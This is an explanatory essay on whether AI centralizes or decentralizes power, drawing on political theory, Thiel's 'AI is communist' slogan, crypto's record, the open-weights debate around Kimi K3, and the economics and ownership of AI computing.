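# Does AI centralize or decentralize power?

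## What does it mean for a technology to centralize power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of techniques that let computers draw inferences from data, produce text and images, and carry out tasks that used to need a person. Its best-known products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software or, as "agents", carry out multi-step jobs on someone's behalf. People disagree about how AI affects the distribution of power. Some expect a handful of companies and governments to end up controlling decisions that many people used to share, a view the investor Peter Thiel summed up as "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist". Others expect ordinary people to gain abilities that only large organizations used to have.

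Specialists take the first possibility seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, during which the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning. Power centralization ranked among the five most severe. The panel put the chance that it would have a catastrophic result within five years above 10 percent, even with pragmatic safeguards. These estimates are opinions, and very different outcomes meet the threshold for "catastrophic", from a million deaths to $100 billion in losses.

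### Power, access and control

The word "power" has two common senses, and much of the argument about AI comes from switching between them. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) separates "power to", which is roughly ability, from "power over", which is a relation between two parties. On a definition that goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he otherwise wouldn't. She can do this by helping or harming him directly, by changing his options, or by changing what he believes and wants.

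Optimists about AI mostly think of power as the ability to do things ("power to"), while pessimists mostly think of it as control over others ("power over"). Both can be right about the same event. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer gains an ability when they draft a legal letter with a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot also gains a little power over the tenant, because it can decide which letters the chatbot will write.

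For Lazar, how much power one party has over others depends on how strongly it can affect them, how much of their lives it can affect, and how many people it can affect. Reaching many people can make up for having only a weak effect on each. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a percent has almost no power over any one voter but a great deal over the result.

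A technology centralizes power when it shifts control over decisions that affect many people toward fewer people or organizations. Control here means being able to set a system's terms, change it or switch it off, while access means only being able to use it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology or capability to more users, firms and countries. Concentration is how much of a market or resource its few largest holders have. Each of these can change without the others, so evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

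A technology can widen access to something while concentrating control over it. Suppose a billion people come to rely on one company's assistant for advice about health, money and the law, where before they asked relatives and local professionals or read many different books. Advice is now far more widely available, but the company can change which medical questions the assistant will answer, double the price, or withdraw the service from a country, and its users have to live with the decision. Nobody had that kind of control over the earlier sources of advice.

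Smaller versions of this have already happened. Lazar describes image generators and chatbots that refuse requests under vague terms of service, with no recourse for the user. In an earlier paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar proposes a general rule that the more people come to rely on a piece of software, the more it centralizes power. That seems too strong without the condition given in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), that decision-making power shifts to the provider when users do not understand a system's purpose and have no real choice about it. If the billion users could move to an equally good rival in an afternoon, the company would have little control over them.

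### How developers build AI, and who holds it

Whether users can leave depends partly on how AI works. A developer first trains a model by having computers process a large body of data and adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good. These numbers are called weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. Running the finished model to answer questions or take actions is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, or computing capacity, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centres. The developer pays for training up front, but someone has to pay for inference each time the model is used.

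With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and everyone else sends requests over the internet. The developer can filter those requests, charge for them or stop answering. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. An open-weight release therefore transfers control as well as access, but only over the released version. The user still needs chips to run it and has no right to the next version. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time and to the firms that build them.

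Models are one layer of what the industry calls the AI stack. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the stack roughly as follows. Far upstream are the companies that design and make chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC, and those that make the machines for printing them, such as ASML. Cloud providers put the chips in data centres and rent out computing time. The largest owners of these data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are called hyperscalers. Other firms supply and label data. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral combine these inputs. Application builders are downstream from them, followed by businesses and consumers. Many companies work at several layers; Google, for example, makes models, rents out computing and sells applications.

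Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organizations in this network. The true number must be larger, since private deals leave no public trace. Power in a network of this size can still be concentrated in a few members, because an upstream supplier's decisions affect everyone who depends on it, directly or through others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, states the economic principle that whoever controls an input no one else can supply controls the output that requires it. The threat is usually that buyers will lose the input altogether, not that its price will rise, since one input tends to be a small share of the final cost.

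### The concentration index and its blind spots

Economists have a standard number for concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the recipe: square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent,

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

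A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises both when firms disappear and when the remaining firms become less equal in size. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The four firms here are equivalent to about 3.3 equal-sized firms.

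American competition authorities regard a score from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderate concentration and anything above 1,800 as high. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the shares would be 40, 30 and 30, and the index would rise by 400 points to 3,400. Under its merger guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice presumes that a merger harms competition when it adds more than 100 points in a market that is already highly concentrated, so it would presume this merger harmful.

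The HHI is useful because anyone can recompute it, but it measures market share, which is only a loose guide to power. The OECD, summarizing a 2018 hearing of its competition committee, warned against confusing market concentration with market power. A firm may have a large share because its product is better, and may lose that share as soon as it no longer is. The HHI also depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. Akimitsu puts the HHI for the use of frontier models near 1,150, which is moderate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies had 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, which implies an HHI of at least 2,580. These figures suggest very different levels of concentration, but they cover different customers and needn't contradict each other.

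Akimitsu has a reasonable answer to the boundary problem for the physical layers. When buyers have no substitute, as with the machines that print the most advanced chips, the market's boundary is fairly clear and a high score reflects a real bottleneck. But at every layer, the index leaves out some things that matter for power. Ten application builders of equal size score 1,000 even if they all rent the same model from one supplier who could cut them off tomorrow. An open-weight model with 70 percent of users adds as much to the index as a closed one with the same share, although users of the open model can keep their copies whatever the developer does. The index also leaves out the power of a government that can give orders to every firm in the market, because the government has no market share.

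### Can a technology favour one political order?

The idea that some inventions favor tyrants and others citizens is much older than AI. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article of October 1945, Orwell complained that the newspapers had skipped the most urgent question about the new weapon: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend toward despotism, while a cheap and simple one gives common people a chance because more of them can own it. Almost any country could make a flintlock musket, so rebels could arm themselves, and Orwell credited the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible. Tanks and bombers needed heavy industry, and by his count only five states could wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and only three by 1945. He thought the bomb would continue the trend.

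Orwell allowed for exceptions, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". AI fits his rule awkwardly. Training a frontier model takes an industrial effort, as building a battleship does, but once the weights are public, copying them costs next to nothing, which was never true of battleships or atom bombs.

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the historian and critic of technology Lewis Mumford distinguished technologies by who directs the work. Democratic technics meant small-scale production under the active direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when machines were involved. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organized armies of workers into what amounted to a machine with human parts. Mumford argued that the modern form, unlike the old, shares out the goods, an arrangement he called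 a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have food, transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities once beyond even a privileged few, provided they take what the system offers and ask for nothing else.

A free chatbot looks democratic by Orwell's test because anyone can have one, but Mumford's test also requires that the user have some say in how it behaves. Mumford was already drawing this distinction between access and control sixty years ago. His history is very sweeping, though, and it is hard to think of evidence that would have changed his mind. He offered it as a warning, not a forecast.

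In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) began with machines whose design happens to settle a question about who holds power. One was a mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. It saved five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. No one seems to have planned these effects, and a different machine might have had different ones.

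Some technologies may leave less room for choice, and Winner distinguished a strong version of this claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that a technology requires a certain political arrangement to work. The atom bomb is his clearest case, because any state that owns one must keep it under a rigid chain of command. Friedrich Engels had argued similarly in 1872 that workers in cotton mills, on railways and on ships would have to submit to authority no matter who owned the equipment. The weak claim is that a technology is more compatible with one political arrangement than with another. For example, advocates of solar power argued that small, scattered installations suit local self-government, without supposing that solar power requires democracy.

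Winner also asked whether the order a technology requires stays within the technical system or spreads to the rest of society. A railway can have strict managers in a free country. Plutonium worried him more, because a government trying to prevent its theft might start to watch citizens and suspend their liberties. A similar argument applies to AI models that could help someone build a weapon. The more dangerous the capability, the stronger the case for restricting access to the weights and monitoring users. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that wide diffusion raises the question of whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities, and concludes that neither concentrated access nor diffusion is automatically safe.

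The usual reply to all three writers is that institutions, such as laws, ownership and political habits, determine who benefits from a technology, and the hardware is incidental. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) applies this argument to AI, using the economist Daron Acemoglu's contrast between "inclusive" institutions, which distribute power broadly, and "extractive" ones, which concentrate power and wealth in a small elite. The paper argues that automated decision-making could entrench hierarchy or support participation, depending on its design.

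Winner partly accepted this reply, but objected that, taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all. The harvester suggests how the two positions fit together. Its price worked against small growers whatever anybody intended. Institutions could have offset that disadvantage, perhaps through a cooperative or public lender that bought machines for small growers to share, but they didn't. Winner's weak claim is therefore the better one to test on AI. People have the most choice when a technology is new, and less as money, equipment and habits become committed to the first decisions.

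### Whose power?

One argument that AI centralizes power is that few organizations can pay for the chips, data centres and staff behind a frontier model. Large operators can spread those costs over more customers, and everyone who uses their models depends on them. Another is that AI lets a ruler or an employer watch many more people with far fewer helpers, because it automates surveillance that, as Lazar points out, takes a great deal of labour by hand.

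The opposing case, that AI decentralizes power, starts from what it lets users do. Expertise that once meant paying a professional by the hour becomes cheap, which Lazar thinks could "radically empower" people who cannot now afford it, if the models prove reliable enough. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Personal agents might let individuals and small groups do work, or challenge opponents, in ways that once required a large staff.

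Both cases can hold at once for different people. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) tracks people, the state and enterprises separately, and divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. It also counts some AI systems as a fourth actor, which is more controversial. A small firm may gain on a large competitor while both become dependent on the same model developer. One party's loss of control is also not always another's gain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that a government can strengthen its hold at the people's expense, but also that several parties can lose control together. A ministry that automates its benefits office with a rented foreign model may gain more control over claimants while losing some independence to the supplier.

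## Is AI communist and crypto libertarian?

Thiel's slogan dates from 31 January 2018, when Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, debated LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at Stanford University. According to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, he said that forces of centralization and decentralization were visible in both technology and politics, and that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist". Crypto here means cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, digital money that works without a bank. The technology news site CTOvision gives a longer version, in which Thiel first says that crypto decentralizes and AI centralizes, then offers the political labels as a more ideological way of putting it.

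Hoffman apparently accepted the contrast between AI and crypto but not the value judgment behind it. crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman* reports that he called crypto "anarchy" and AI "the rule of law". This is a secondhand summary that doesn't include his reasons, but he probably meant that a central authority can protect people as well as watch them, and that people aren't always free without one.

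### How the claim developed

In a 2019 talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*, Thiel placed the slogan in a history of predictions about computing. In 1969, he said, people expected a few large computers to run everything. By 1999 they expected the internet to break up big institutions, and by 2019 they again expected centralization, this time under Google and governments that resembled it. Since the first two forecasts had failed, Thiel thought the contrarian bet was on a return to decentralization. The slogan therefore described a consensus he was betting against. He also said the outcome depended on what people chose to build.

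He explained the word "communist" at a lecture in New York on 13 November 2019, quoted in Boing Boing (2019). He said the AI applications people mostly talked about used large amounts of data to learn more about people than they knew about themselves. He thought this could make communism work as a political theory, though perhaps not as an economic one, and called it "Leninist". He added that AI was "literally communist" because China loved AI and hated crypto.

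Thiel later put more weight on surveillance. NBC San Diego reported that in Miami in October 2021, he said people who worried about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with superhuman abilities, were overlooking the surveillance AI that would come first. He called surveillance AI a "communist totalitarian technology". He was more careful in an interview with the radio host Hewitt (2023), *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines And Xi, The CCP*. He said that technology is in some ways neutral, because people decide how to use it, but that a particular technology can still lean toward central control or away from it. This is close to Winner's weak claim that some technologies suit one political arrangement better than another.

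Thiel himself gave a counterargument in a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes in part. He considered why the Chinese Communist Party might hold AI back. The big internet companies had helped the Party control the population, but they had also given people another way to organize. If a technology had an 80 percent chance of strengthening the Party's control and a 20 percent chance of weakening it, a party obsessed with control might find 20 percent too high. Thiel pointed out that the Party had pushed aside Jack Ma of Alibaba and other founders, and thought it might treat AI the same way, though he said he didn't fully believe the argument.

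The overall argument is that AI improves with more data and bigger computers, so it favours whoever can gather both. On this view, AI's most important use is watching people. A ruling party that wants to do this has eagerly adopted AI, but it rejects crypto because crypto has no central record-keeper for the party to command.

### Which communism?

"Communist" can mean at least three things here. Under central planning, officials decide what the economy produces. Under state ownership, the government owns the factories or, for AI, the data centres and models. Under common ownership, they belong to everybody and anyone may use them. One can exist without the others. For example, a government could own a model and sell access at market prices, and a model that anyone can download is close to common property even if a private company made it.

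Thiel's argument requires a centre that can observe a whole population and act on what it learns, but it does not require any of these ideas in full. Central planning comes closest, though Thiel set aside its economic half in his New York answer. crypto.news makes the economic case by imagining a state that uses AI to forecast its potato harvest, but whether AI helps planners is a separate question. The argument does not require state ownership, since Thiel's own example of centralization was Google. Common ownership would weaken his argument, because people who hold their own copies of a model depend less on any centre.

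Boing Boing objected that mass surveillance has little to do with a revolutionary party leading the way to a classless society. That is a fair objection to the word "communist", but the argument can be made about as well, if less provocatively, with "centralizing".

### The premises about AI

The premise about pooled data fits the AI of 2018 better than today's. Much of the AI people discussed then ranked advertisements, recognized faces or predicted what someone would click on, so a company with records on hundreds of millions of people had a large advantage. Language models learn largely from text that many firms can collect. Training the best ones still takes enormous computers, which supports Thiel's view. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, owning those computers gives it no control over the copies.

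Surveillance is also a smaller part of AI than it seemed in 2019. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet isn't obviously being watched, although the company running the chatbot may keep the conversation. Thiel's worry is still serious, because the same models can take over much of the work of surveillance. His premise is true of one important use of AI, but he applied it to all of AI.

Boing Boing also found it strange to hear this from a founder of Palantir, which sells data analysis to American immigration enforcement. A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but Palantir's sales do show that surveillance AI has eager customers in countries with elections and private property, so the technology doesn't favour communism in particular.

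The premise about China is the weakest. A government's liking for a technology doesn't establish what the technology does, and the Party may want AI for exports, weapons or economic growth. The Party's behaviour in 2026 also fits Thiel's account poorly. Krywko (2026) reports in the Scientific American article *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in July, while Chinese companies were publishing weights that anyone abroad could download and modify. It would be strange for the Party to encourage this if AI were useful to it mainly as an instrument of control.

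Thiel's defenders could cite the blogger thezvi, who argues in *On Kimi K3* that China is behind in computing and gains from openness for now, and who expects the Party to clamp down hard once it thinks a model is dangerous. The Party can give orders to Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights, but it cannot retrieve copies already abroad.

### Cryptocurrency's record

The claim that crypto is libertarian depends on how a cryptocurrency works. With ordinary electronic money, a bank keeps the record of who owns what, and it can freeze an account or reverse a payment. Bitcoin replaces the bank's record with a public ledger, called a blockchain, with copies kept on thousands of computers. An owner authorizes a payment with a secret number, the private key. Computers called miners then compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of payments to the ledger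 for a reward in new coins. The other computers reject any block that breaks the rules.

This does remove the central record-keeper. Crypto.news explains that nobody can take coins without the owner's private key, and that people who dislike a currency's direction can split off, or "fork", their own version, as the founders of Bitcoin Cash did.

Thiel knew from experience that such designs can fail. He told the 2019 audience that he had started PayPal to free people's money from central banks. He said electronic money was decentralizing in theory but had allowed more control in practice, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American authorities became better at tracking payments. He also described an early gold-backed digital currency that was encrypted and had servers in several countries. But a company was behind it, and the authorities prosecuted its founders and closed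 it. Thiel thinks Bitcoin's inventor has stayed anonymous for this reason.

Bitcoin has no company to prosecute, but mining it has economies of scale. Miners with cheap electricity and specialized chips drive out hobbyists. Because a small miner might wait years to win a block, most miners join pools that share the rewards, and a pool's operator usually chooses which payments go into its blocks. Anyone with more than half of the total mining power could reverse their own recent payments and block other people's, though they still couldn't spend other people's coins without their keys. The pool GHash.io briefly passed half in June 2014, then its share fell as miners left. In 2024 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, often produced more than half of new blocks between them. Miners can switch pools in minutes, which limits how far operators can abuse their power.

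Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining in 2022 with a system called staking. Participants lock up coins as a deposit, and each participant's chance of being picked to add the next block is proportional to their deposit. Many owners stake through services that pool their coins. In 2023 the largest of these, Lido, accounted for nearly a third of all staked coins. Ethereum needs the agreement of two-thirds of the stake to make blocks final, so a group with more than a third could hold up the process. Lido divides its coins among dozens of separate operators, so its share overstates how much it acts as a single group.

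Exchanges depart further from the libertarian picture. Many people buy coins on an exchange and leave them there, so the exchange holds the keys and the customer has only an entry in its private records, much as with a bank. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. Companies that issue coins pegged to the dollar can also freeze them, as Circle did in August 2022 for addresses the U.S. Treasury had sanctioned.

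Some crypto projects let the holders of a token vote on how to run them. One token usually carries one vote, so wealthier holders can buy more influence. The analysis company Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in several major such projects, fewer than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power.

Crypto is libertarian for people who keep their own keys, but much less so for people who rely on an exchange. Thiel's comparison favored crypto because he compared crypto's design with AI's applications. In ordinary use, both involve large intermediaries.

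### The label changes sides

In July 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, used "communism" in nearly the opposite sense. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, and promised to publish its weights. Ball responded with a long post on X. Krywko reports its most quoted claim, that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which Ball called "a dystopian hellscape".

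thezvi reprints the post with its reasoning. Ball praised the model and said that copying from American rivals couldn't explain its performance. He then argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress at the frontier, because they deter spending on the data centres that progress requires. If private firms could no longer earn a return on frontier models, the state would end up providing AI as a public good, a kind of "digital public infrastructure". Ball said China was proposing exactly this. He had also heard it closer to home. While he was in government, self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing eleven or twelve figures, which is to say at least $10 billion, so that start-ups could train models at public expense and give them away.

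Thiel had called AI communist because a few organizations would control it. Ball used the word to describe what might happen if nobody could charge for AI. Ball's argument begins with common ownership and ends with state ownership, so it depends on whether the first would lead to the second.

The first stage alone looks more anarchist than communist, since a command economy is unlikely to be built on models that no government can recall. Ball came close to calling it anarchist. In the same post, he described open-weight models as "effectively ungovernable" and compared their supporters' strategy to *The Art of Not Being Governed*, James Scott's book about the hill peoples of Southeast Asia who lived beyond the reach of states. Scott describes the book in its subtitle as an anarchist history.

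The post drew a lot of hostility, much of it from people who took it for OpenAI's official view. Ball answered that most of his critics didn't know his earlier writing, which had praised open software and urged America to lead in open-source AI. He stood by that work, but thought frontier models were approaching the point where publishing their weights would be too dangerous for national security, though they had not reached it yet. This security argument could be right even if the economic one is wrong.

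Nathan Lambert, who builds and writes about open models, thought the communism comparison "missed the mark" and blamed much of the reaction on Ball's failure to explain the word. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, though, he accepted most of Ball's economic argument. Strong open models reduce what closed developers can charge, which leaves them less to reinvest and lowers their valuations. Lambert thinks this is good for society because it spreads AI through the economy, makes power less concentrated in a few labs and allows more time to deal with new capabilities. He doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

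### Who would pay for free models?

Ball's argument depends on how long a model keeps its lead over free alternatives and how much profit remains afterwards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until a free model matches it. The developer needs six months to break even. If a free equivalent arrives after three months and the profit then disappears, the developer loses half its investment, and investors will be slower to fund the next model.

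Some profit would remain even with free weights, because somebody still has to pay for inference, and Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that this cost grows with sales. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 only modestly below the leading American models, according to thezvi, who would pay ten times as much for the best model on a large share of tasks. Open weights push the price of a closed model they match toward the cost of running it, but a closed developer whose model is cheaper to run or better suited to the task can still make money at that price.

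Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) gives the most direct rebuttal. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. That definition doesn't require the state to supply it. Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, became the basis of Android and of much of the cloud business. Companies funded Linux because they made their money on things that worked with it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published a week after the Kimi announcement, appeals to the same precedent. Microsoft rents out computing, so it benefits when models are cheap and plentiful.

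Linux is a weaker precedent than it looks, because programmers could build it a piece at a time, whereas training a large model means paying for a great deal of computing before anyone knows how good the result will be. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), who write in support of open models, argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that these models, unlike earlier open-source software, need substantial data and computing to create and maintain. They therefore doubt that openness alone can fully democratize access. thezvi acknowledges that Google gives Android away, but doubts that giving models away makes financial sense at the current level of spending on AI.

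Ball can consistently claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach it, though Stout says he can't. A new vaccine may be worth far more to the public than to a company whose competitors can copy it the next week, which is a standard argument for patents and public research. The same could be true of frontier models if copying became fast and complete enough.

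That hadn't happened by July 2026. Within three days of unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscriptions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that such companies keep earning from subscriptions and paid access after they publish their weights, while other firms spread the model by running it in their data centres. Moonshot was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. This is good evidence that private money will support an open-weight developer that follows the frontier. It is weaker evidence about who would pay to lead, because, as Lambert notes, catching up costs less than finding the next advance. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models but keep their best ones closed.

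Stout thinks a complaint about unfair trade is more plausible than one about communism. A state-backed competitor might give models away to ruin an American industry, which trade lawyers call dumping. But a company that sells below cost to drive out rivals normally has to raise its prices later to recover the losses, and it's hard to raise the price of a file everyone already has. A developer could still publish its models until competitors were weak, then keep the next one closed. Lambert suspects Chinese officials have something similar in mind, with wide adoption first and profits later, as in cars and solar panels.

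If private developers stopped funding frontier models, the state could take over, but so could chipmakers and cloud companies, which sell more when good models are free. If these companies did, open models would depend on a few very large private sponsors, who would decide what to build next.

State funding would not determine who controls a model either. A government that paid for a model and published the weights would choose the next project, but it couldn't stop people from using the copies they had. If it kept the weights and ran the model as a public service, it would have the same control over users as the developer of any closed model. Ball's phrase "digital public infrastructure" covers both arrangements, but only the second would give the state the kind of power over its citizens that Thiel worried about.

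## Does the cost of computing keep AI in a few hands?

Thiel and Ball assumed that frontier models are very expensive to make. If most of that cost is the same however many people use the model, a developer with many customers can undercut one with few, even if their engineers are equally good. This economy of scale helps explain why a town usually has one electricity grid, and pessimists about AI expect it to leave a few companies, or even one, in control of the best models.

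### How scale lowers the cost per user

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that training a model is a large fixed cost, the same for a thousand users as for a billion. Adapting the model to a particular job, such as reading medical records, is a smaller fixed cost, and running it costs comparatively little per request. Because one model can do many jobs, its developer can also spread the cost of training over many industries.

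Call the fixed cost F, the number of users q, and the cost of serving one user c. The average cost per user is then

F/q + c,

which falls as q rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each spend $10 billion a year on research and training, and that serving a user costs either of them $20 a year. One has 500 million users and the other has 100 million. Their average costs are

- larger developer: $10 billion / 500 million + $20 = $40
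- smaller developer: $10 billion / 100 million + $20 = $120

If both developers charge $60 per user, the larger makes a profit of $10 billion a year and the smaller loses $6 billion. A developer with fixed costs F and a cost per user of c needs F/(p − c) users to break even at price p, which is 250 million users here.

If both developers grow fivefold, their average costs fall to $24 and $40. The gap between them shrinks from $80 to $16, and both make money at a price of $60. But if the fixed cost also grows fivefold, to $50 billion, their average costs return to $40 and $120. The advantage of size therefore lasts only if the cost of staying at the frontier grows as fast as the number of paying users.

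That cost has grown quickly so far. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled each year, and that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. The final training run is only part of F, because developers also run many experiments. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and training, which suggests a fixed cost of around $8 billion for computing alone. The other half went to serving users, which is the cost c. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A developer has to pay F repeatedly, because customers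 leave for newer models.

### What a newcomer has to buy

Even a company with enough money can't reach the frontier quickly. A few companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips, and fewer still can manufacture them. The chips also need a lot of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the needs of about 1.5 million American homes. That capacity had tripled in each of the two previous years. A new grid connection of this size can take years to arrange.

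Developers that rent their computing get better prices if they commit early to multi-year contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and its share prospectus describes these as costing "significantly more" than comparable multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In the formula, a firm without long leases has a higher c as well as a higher F/q.

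The long leases involve very large sums. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported future commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due within a year, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the amount due in the first year, although its revenue had just grown by 47 percent in three months.

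The headline figure is more than Anthropic is certain to owe. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. Other parts are much firmer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion or more whether or not it uses the computing capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it.

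Few organizations could persuade a landlord to sign such a lease, because few could raise the money. Anthropic raised $141 billion before it went public, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In November it sold $81.3 billion of shares in its initial public offering, breaking the $75 billion record set five months earlier by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

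Selling shares to the public spreads ownership but not necessarily control. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. Some large investors, described in the filing as "strategic business partners", hold shares with no ordinary vote.

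Computing power also helps companies recruit. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious experiments, so a newcomer may have to pay extra to hire them away from the leading companies.

### Who owns the computers, and who uses them

The five hyperscalers, rather than the companies best known for AI, own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that their share was 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's capacity, largely because it designs its own chips. To compare chips, Epoch AI converts each type into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on how many simple calculations it can do per second. The conversion is rough, and the count leaves out chips smuggled into China.

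These companies were also spending faster than ever. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected total AI investment, including spending by other builders, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output.

The use of AI computing appears to be distributed differently from its ownership. Epoch AI estimated in May that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Including the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still under half. The rest went to uses such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see, running open-weight models, and work in biology and robotics.

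Epoch AI's more detailed figures, published in September, are consistent with this. Measured in H100s, its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for xAI. They add up to about 6.1 million, which is 31 percent of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold, or 38 percent of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither company discloses how much of its computing goes to its lab. DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

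Every lab in this group had less than three times the computing of the fifth-placed one. Computing also did not determine which labs did well. Anthropic had much less of it than OpenAI in 2025 but was catching up in revenue.

But the leaders' share is likely to rise. OpenAI quadrupled its computing in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent between them and both kept quadrupling their computing each year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 percent within five. This is an extrapolation more than a forecast, because long before then the two labs would find it hard to grow faster than the chip industry that supplies them.

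### Landlords and tenants

The gap between ownership and use exists because the owners rent out much of their computing. This renting is the best evidence against the idea that whoever owns the data centres will control AI. Anthropic became a leading developer while owning very few computers. It rents from Google, whose own lab competes with it, and in 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's first large data centre and part of the second. xAI's parent, SpaceX, also rents to Google. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI computing but also rents from Google, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave.

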